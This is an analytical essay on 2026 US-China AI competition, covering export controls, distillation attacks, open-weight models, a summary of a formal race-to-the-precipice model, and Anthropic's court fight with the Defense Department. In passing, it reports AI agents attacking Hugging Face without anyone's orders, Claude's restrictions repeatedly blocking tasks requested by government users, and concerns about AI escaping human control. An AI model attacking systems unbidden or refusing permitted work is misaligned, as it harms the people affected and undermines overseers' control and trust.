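Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The most careful estimates come from two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Import AI (2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports UK AISI's own results for GLM-5.2. In July the two bodies jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

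| Chinese model | Tester | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | About 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out 6 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | A complete hacking operation | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than 7 months earlier |
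| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 on average; the best American models reached step 28.5 |

The gap seems to be wider on long tasks than on short ones. In a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, control of the target machine, in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. It finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which is enough to threaten a small, badly defended company.

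Other estimates of China's lag vary more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a Mozilla report, puts the lag for open-weight models at four months. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the researcher Chris McGuire, puts the lag at six to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could grow to nine.

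Measuring a lag in months can mislead in two ways. Comparisons of released models omit those that companies withhold, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If American progress has roughly doubled in speed, a steady six-month lag also now means a capability gap about twice as large as before.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made compute scarce in China. Executives at Chinese laboratories say the shortage is a main constraint, according to Anthropic's paper, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said growth in its cloud business would slow until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames the controls for both.

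The controls have not produced a long lead in the four years since they began, and there are several possible explanations. McGuire repeats the White House's statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which would mean that the company got around the controls. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency.

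A large company can also obtain enough compute for a single training run. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that capacity. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the servers in the Supermicro case would hold about 50,000 chips. The controls probably limit the training run itself less than the thousands of experiments before it and the service to customers after it. That would fit with Alibaba's trouble in its cloud business.

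Chipmakers say export controls backfire. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that Chinese competitors had gained from its absence. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls and still hasn't caught up. Anthropic's argument is stronger on present evidence, given how little Huawei produces, but Huang's is about the long run, and a protected home market does help a new industry. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) notes that the November rule followed Huang's departure from the company.

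*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If the derived part is large, slowing American development would slow China as well, but if it is small, China would catch up. Anyone who wants to slow American development therefore needs to know how large the derived part is, which today's gap does not show.

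### Protection against distillation

Anthropic also wants to stop distillation attacks, in which a developer opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, sends the company's model up to millions of queries, and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei wrote in a July statement on Anthropic's website that distillation cannot give China a better model than the American original but can bring it within a few months of the frontier.

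Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal, and wants American companies to be able to share information about attackers with one another and the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill on the subject. McGuire doubts that the government can stop the attacks altogether. He would make them harder to carry out by denying Chinese companies the compute for the parts of training that they can't copy.

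There is fairly strong evidence that distillation attacks happen. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report them, and Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, though it could have picked up that habit from Claude's answers on the web. It is harder to tell how much the attacks contribute to the resulting models' capabilities, because most public claims come from the companies that want protection.

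Those companies are in an awkward position because they trained their own models on other people's writing. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers' ability to learn from copyrighted material. A narrow law could distinguish reading a public page from using fake accounts to break a contract. A broader law could treat model outputs as property. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports advocates' fear that this could in effect restrict open models whose developers had copied nothing.

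### A coalition of democracies and a market for American AI

In his June essay, Amodei says he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines freely among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also align their safety rules, speed up one another's approval of new medicines, defend one another with AI, and promise not to use it for repression. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, so he objects to treating AI as just another technology to spread abroad.

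The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs. Amodei calls two bills then before Congress a good first step on the supply chain. MATCH concerns allied controls on chipmaking machines, and OVERWATCH would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales.

The supply chain gives the coalition something valuable to offer, which most alliances built on shared values lack. But the coalition would require the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales to a very large customer, mostly for the sake of an American lead, and to rely on the US government. The June order against Anthropic's models also applied to citizens of allied countries, so their governments may well want some AI that the Commerce Department can't shut off.

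OpenAI emphasizes distribution through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which began in May 2025. The programme helps governments build data centres in their own countries and offers a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In return, partner countries invest in American data centres. OpenAI presents this as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, with a one-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi.

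One defense of the choice is that the Emirates would otherwise have bought Chinese equipment, but this is an argument for American leadership more than for democracy. Amodei's coalition would at least require members to reject AI-powered repression, although he doesn't say who would check. Anthropic has made its own compromises, including taking investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in its September 2025 funding round.

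### Power and data centres at home

Building the best models in the United States takes a lot of electricity, and the country's grid is short of it. Anthropic wants faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear plants and for the long-distance lines that carry power to data centres. Every large developer wants something similar.

One objection to building more data centres is that households will pay for them through higher electricity bills. Anthropic has promised to pay for the transmission lines and substations its data centres need and to cover any increases in electricity prices they cause, and it wants the whole industry to do the same. Microsoft and OpenAI made similar pledges in January 2026.

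A company knows what a substation cost from the invoice, but it has to estimate how much a data centre raises electricity prices. If a new data centre adds $2 to the price of each megawatt-hour in a region where other customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, those customers pay an extra $200 million a year. To honour the pledge, someone has to work out what the price would have been without the data centre, and the company has a financial incentive to underestimate the increase. State utility regulators could do the calculation and make the pledge binding.

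The pledges did not reassure voters, who sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about water and air pollution as well as utility bills, but the pledges deal only with bills. Amodei had argued in June that hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, paying for the power lines won't end it. Faster federal permits for power plants won't either, since the measures were about what towns allow to be built.

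### Open-weight models

Developers split publicly over open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

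The letter's strongest argument is about diffusion. A hospital or small company can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it, keep its data private and avoid depending on one supplier. If American companies offer no good open models, people who want these benefits will use Chinese ones. Anthropic's paper had played this down in May because Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, but in July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.

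The letter concedes that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified copies. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed company would miss.

Three days after the letter, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that banning American businesses from using them would not stop terrorists or the Chinese army. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he suspects it helps attackers more, because an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence takes years.

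Neither side can settle this in general, and the answer probably differs by field. A software company can patch a flaw within days of finding it, so open models may well help defenders in cybersecurity. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. This supports Amodei's tests, at least for biology, but tests alone don't stop a developer from releasing a model. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and that China would have to agree to them.

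Some control over a model remains after its release. Kimi K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and McGuire notes that it needs advanced chips, nearly all of them American and in the cloud. Customer checks by cloud providers, which Microsoft favours, could therefore catch some misuse, though they will catch less as smaller models gain the same capabilities.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. Two days before the letter, Axios described OpenAI as united with Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open models, but OpenAI then signed the letter. A spokesperson said that OpenAI supports open models within a national framework, which the company has not defined.

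### Who gains

| Policy | Who stands to profit | Who stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which face weaker Chinese rivals and fewer competing buyers for scarce chips | Nvidia, makers of chipmaking machines, and data centres that rent to Chinese customers |
| Exemption for American buyers in the five added countries | Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which run data centres abroad | Local cloud companies |
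| Action against distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models | Meta and smaller developers that want to learn from rivals' outputs |
| Export of American AI | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia | Foreign developers, such as Mistral |
| Faster permits for power | All the developers | People who live near the plants and lines |
| Freedom to release open weights | Nvidia and the cloud companies, which sell the chips and computing time that any model needs; Meta, which can undercut rivals | Anthropic most of all, since it sells only closed models |

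Critics of Anthropic rely heavily on the last row. The Next Web quotes one critic who attributes the company's refusal to sign to its "corporate economic strategy", and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture. Their case would be stronger if Anthropic had asked for the ban on Chinese models, which would have directly helped its sales, but Amodei argued against the ban. Mandatory tests would still take a larger share of income from a company that gives its models away than from one that charges for them.

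Anthropic has commercial interests on both sides of the debate over chip export controls. It gains from weaker Chinese competitors, but the controls it asks Washington for would limit the sales of Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Microsoft's position is easier to predict from its commercial interests. In February 2025 it urged the new administration to loosen the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries where it was building data centres.

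## Whether a national lead helps or harms safety

Anthropic defends a long American lead partly as a safety measure. A country well ahead of its rivals can slow down when its models become dangerous, while a country in a close race may feel that it can't. Critics answer that pursuing a lead makes everyone careless. Both sides could be right, since a secure lead could give a country room to slow down even if the race to gain it made everyone careless.

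The argument that a national lead improves safety has three premises: the leading country can slow down without losing its lead, it sets the rules for everyone else, and the world would be worse off if an authoritarian state led.

### Whether the leader would slow down

In September, Amodei wrote that any slowdown by democracies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He warned that if American companies slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

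This shows only that a leader can slow down. The lead over China is shared by American companies that compete with each other. Anthropic's nearest competitor is OpenAI, not DeepSeek, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers to other American companies long before a Chinese one caught up. American developers can use the lead to slow down only if a law or an agreement holds them all back together. Amodei's plan includes such a step, but without it, a longer lead would leave each company under the same competitive pressure as before.

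Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He wants Anthropic in the lead because competitors are then more likely to copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top, but they are also more likely to speed up.

Most safety rules don't require a national lead, though a real slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce America's tenfold advantage in compute by perhaps 1% or 2%, leaving it with about 9.8 times as much as China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that China is more than a fast follower, since it leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and its government has often redirected huge amounts of capital when it saw an opportunity. This record is a good reason to doubt that the tenfold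 advantage will last, but it doesn't make testing a model more expensive.

### Whether the leader sets the rules

The leading country may shape the rules for AI, as Anthropic expects, but it can also decide against common rules. When President Trump, whose country leads in AI, met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

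Xi's position is weak evidence of what China would do if it led. Limits on the most capable models would bind American companies first, so China gives up little by supporting them while it is behind. The American position is stronger evidence against the premise, because the United States has the lead now and is not using it to write international safety rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that the competition has impeded an international framework for safe AI.

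### Whether authoritarian control would be worse

Anthropic's best argument for this premise is that powerful AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which restricted how far they could go, but AI could do that work instead. Amodei also warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Even Shultz, who is very critical of Amodei, accepts that China already uses AI for censorship and predictive policing.

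*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself and doesn't show that the country threatens others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The objection is correct but incomplete, because a government that could fight with machines would also need less cooperation from its own people to start a war.

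A more damaging objection is that the winner may not control what it builds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes that the same systems will obey their governments. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the view that advanced AI will be very hard to control, so that a race is "just competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone". The argument that a national lead helps safety therefore depends on the winner's ability to align its AI.

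### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could lead developers to take risks that none of them would take alone.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

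A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose both start at the same level of safety, *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a hundredth:

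- Its chance of winning rises by a hundredth. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, which here is just *s*, so the team gains *s*/100.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now a hundredth more likely to end in disaster. This costs it 1/200.

A team gains more than it loses by cutting safety whenever *s* is above one half, so both teams keep cutting until *s* reaches one half. The chance of disaster is then 50%, though either team could have chosen full safety. The general formula for this case is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams would each choose a safety of 0.2 and face an 80% chance of disaster.

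The result also depends on what the teams know. With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The last row is closest to the present contest, because governments and companies can test one another's released models. In that case the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. Suppose its lead is 0.3 and enmity (*e*) is 1. If it chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could win with a safety just under 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader can be sure of winning only if it lowers its safety to 0.3.

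The model partly supports Anthropic's position. A larger lead increases the leader's safety if enmity stays the same, but a policy that extends the lead may also increase enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If chip controls raised the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 1, safety would fall to 0.3, but if enmity rose only to 0.6, safety would rise to 0.5. In this version of the model, the controls improve safety when they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

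The value of winning, *e* × *s*, also supports the pessimists on LessWrong. If safety (*s*) is 0.1, winning is worth at most a tenth as much as a safe AI, however bad the rival is.

Enmity in the model, *e*, can reflect real stakes as well as hostility. If a Chinese victory really would be a catastrophe, a high *e* is accurate, and friendlier speeches would not change it. But trust between governments can lower the part of *e* that comes from misjudging each other's intentions.

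The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when none of them knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. This suggests that companies could increase risk by publishing measures of their progress. But the model assumes that the teams have no agreement, and a verified agreement would require such information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

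The paper also lists some simplifications in its model. Real teams might know one another's capabilities only roughly, hate some rivals more than others, or adjust over time instead of reaching an equilibrium at once. Readers who discussed the paper in *AI arms race*, on LessWrong, suggested adding a government regulator and allowing for safety work that makes a product more effective. The model also has a single finish line, so no team can slow down for six months and then speed up, and it leaves out copying and theft. Its percentages show the direction of each factor's effect but are useless as forecasts.

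### How the developers resolve the conflict

Amodei thinks a national lead can help safety by letting democracies slow down. In January 2026 he had thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By September he wanted democracies to slow by no more than their lead and to protect that lead by withholding chips, stopping distillation and improving security at AI companies.

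Zuckerberg thinks the United States has no lead to spare. According to Pielemeier and colleagues' summary, his August essay argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the country its lead. That lead is usually estimated at four to eight months, so one month is between an eighth and a quarter of it. Repeated delays would not necessarily add up. If every American model came out a month late but its developer kept working in the meantime, the gap between released models would shrink by one month, once. It would keep shrinking only if work on each model had to wait for the release of the previous one.

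The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his agenda. The essay promotes open-source AI, and Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, reluctantly agreed with it on that point but otherwise called it self-serving. A Chinese developer can download an open model on the day of its release, and Zuckerberg also wants legal protection for distillation. If a month's delay could lose the lead, these policies could lose it faster. He might answer that leadership means having the world use American models, which open weights do encourage, but a month's delay at the frontier would then matter much less.

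OpenAI emphasizes shared standards. Under the "common limits" that Pachocki proposed in November, every developer would stop at the same points, so nobody would gain by being careless. This is close to the solution implied by the race model, an agreement that gets developers out of the equilibrium. It doesn't require a national lead, but Chinese developers would have to take part.

### How much time a lead can buy

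Suppose a coalition of democracies is six months ahead and slows to half its usual pace, while its rivals continue at the old pace. The gap closes by half a month every month and disappears after a year. In that year the coalition makes six months' worth of progress, so it gains six extra months for safety work. If it stopped completely instead, its rivals would catch up after six months, and it would gain the same amount of time. However it slows down, the coalition can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, unless its rivals slow down too. If it wants to finish two months ahead, it can gain only four months.

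The result changes if rivals copy models or obtain more chips. In each case below, the coalition starts six months ahead and works at half pace.

| What the rivals do | Their pace | When they catch up | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue independently | 100% | After 12 months | 6 months |
| Obtain more chips and speed up by a quarter | 125% | After 8 months | 4 months |
| Copy the newest models, cut the gap to two months at once, then continue independently | 100% | After 4 months | 2 months |
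| Depend on copying for half their progress, so that half slows with the coalition | 75% | After 24 months | 12 months |
| Lose access to the models they copied and can't replace them | 50% | Never, at these speeds | No fixed limit |

Copying lets Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels", as Chhabra told the Senate, but it also makes their pace depend on that of the companies they copy. The essay *America First* suggests, in what it calls speculation, that American companies could slow their releases without slowing their internal work as much. That would protect the lead, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

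Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. A six-month lead provides that much time only in the table's rows with more optimistic assumptions. All the rows are also based on steady speeds, but a rival that automated its own research during the slowdown could accelerate suddenly.

### Agreement with China

A longer slowdown probably needs China's consent. People who want to pause AI mostly accept this. Astral Codex Ten quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks primarily for an international pause enforced by a treaty.

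Amodei also wants to coordinate with China. Pielemeier and colleagues say Anthropic's ideas include a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the arms talks that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on each side. Each side could check the other's launchers by satellite, whereas an AI treaty would need inspectors inside companies.

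A treaty would also have to settle who stays ahead. alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no good reason for Chinese leaders to accept a lower limit than the Americans, and expects either a continuing race or a deal with the same limit for both. An equal limit would let China catch up to that level. A treaty that limited only speed would preserve the American lead, so China might refuse to sign it.

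The 1972 agreement did allow the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, partly because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. China might likewise accept a lower ceiling in return for something else, most obviously chips. But Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls". The controls may give Washington leverage, but it can't bargain with them if it is never willing to relax them.

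A narrow deal would be easier because neither country would have to give up its position in the race. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

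The channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without anyone's orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Amodei applauded the White House for setting up the channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November for about an hour, their third meeting that year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency's account does not mention this agreement. It says Xi asked for more coordination on AI's security risks and Trump proposed cooperation on farm products,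 energy and super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

None of these commitments limits what either country may train. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the companies inflame the rivalry

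Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology executives promoted the story of a race because it served their interests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation.

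Anthropic uses the rivalry with China differently. It argues that the rivalry limits how far companies should slow down, while still asking for mandatory tests. But an official who accepts that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger may conclude that the tests are too risky as well.

Shultz accuses Amodei of inflaming tensions with the country the United States most needs to work with, and of implying without evidence that people in China don't care about alignment. The evidence on whether they care is mixed. Xi has called for human control of AI, but Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights even though British and American testers had found its safeguards weak. The effect on diplomacy is harder to establish. The two governments announced their dialogue less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay, and their leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department moved to tighten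 its chip restrictions. Hostile language and export controls did not prevent talks, although they may help explain why the talks produced so little.

Bauschard accepts that the United States has to keep up with China but thinks Amodei never explains what the United States should lead in. One country could have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and drones. A few months' advantage on benchmarks may disappear with the next release, and it matters militarily only if it produces something the other side can't counter.

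He also cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on how China might respond if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This danger would be greatest if the United States achieved the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. This scenario is speculative, as is Anthropic's expectation that such a lead would persuade China to cooperate.

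## Limits on government use of AI

The case for keeping democracies ahead in AI assumes that they won't use it against their own citizens. In the June essay, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies but also warns that AI could help an elected government get around the laws and institutions that restrain it.

Elected governments, like dictators, depend on people to carry out their orders. Amodei thinks trained soldiers are more likely to object to an illegal order than a fully automated drone army. The cost of labour also limits surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to review one person's purchases and movements. Covering 340 million Americans once a year would take about 170,000 full-time analysts. If a model could do the same work for ten cents a person, it would cost $34 million a year and require no change in the law.

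Government misuse of AI is not among the four risks in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, so the tests and blocking powers the framework proposes would do little about it.

### Amodei's four proposals

Anthropic published detailed frameworks on model testing and job losses alongside the essay, but Amodei's ideas on civil liberties get only a short paragraph each.

Amodei wants courts, legislation and senior human overseers to govern fully autonomous weapons and any system that coordinates them. The main American rule is currently Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A defense secretary can rewrite it without congressional approval. Amodei proposes giving a court or legal panel an "off switch", training the weapons to seek out legitimate authority, or both.

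The switch is the simpler option, and it would help if a weapon's AI began to misbehave on its own. But an enemy who got hold of it could disarm the country, and judges work too slowly to keep up with a battle. Training a weapon to recognise legitimate authority is harder. After a disputed election, for instance, people may disagree about who holds that authority, and the developer would have settled the question in advance through training.

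Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but he would ban their use at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 stops federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The Insurrection Act gives broad authorisation, and the 1878 law doesn't apply to local police, whom Amodei's ban would cover. His ban is probably the easiest of his proposals to write into law, though a software update could quickly turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one.

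Amodei's third proposal is to require agencies to use a warrant or other legal process to get personal data they can now buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Agencies can still buy similar data from brokers without one. The House passed a bill to close this loophole in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Closing it would not stop an agency from using AI to analyze public posts or the government's own files, even though Amodei's warning is about the analysis of "widely available information".

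Finally, anyone facing adverse government action would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants a lawyer, but in most civil and administrative cases people must find and pay for their own lawyer, and no general rule gives them tools to match the government's. Amodei suggests extending the Sixth Amendment right, due process or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act.

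This proposal conflicts with holding back dangerous models. In April 2026, according to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. If a regulator used such a model to build a case against a small business, Anthropic would have to give the business access too. It would be better for the regulator to use a weaker model, which Amodei's wording allows. He doesn't say who would pay for the citizen's AI, a product his company sells.

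### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had already tried to impose limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public record of what happened. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

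That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department answered that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact on the government's side, because commanders would not want to depend on a call to a software company. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor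 about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

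Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out the designation under that law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could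 not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The other law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about deployed models, the judges noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions for ever. They also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

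The worry about reliability had some basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

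Still, every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That seems right, because the majority's reading of a law about sabotage also lets the department punish a supplier for refusing a contract clause.

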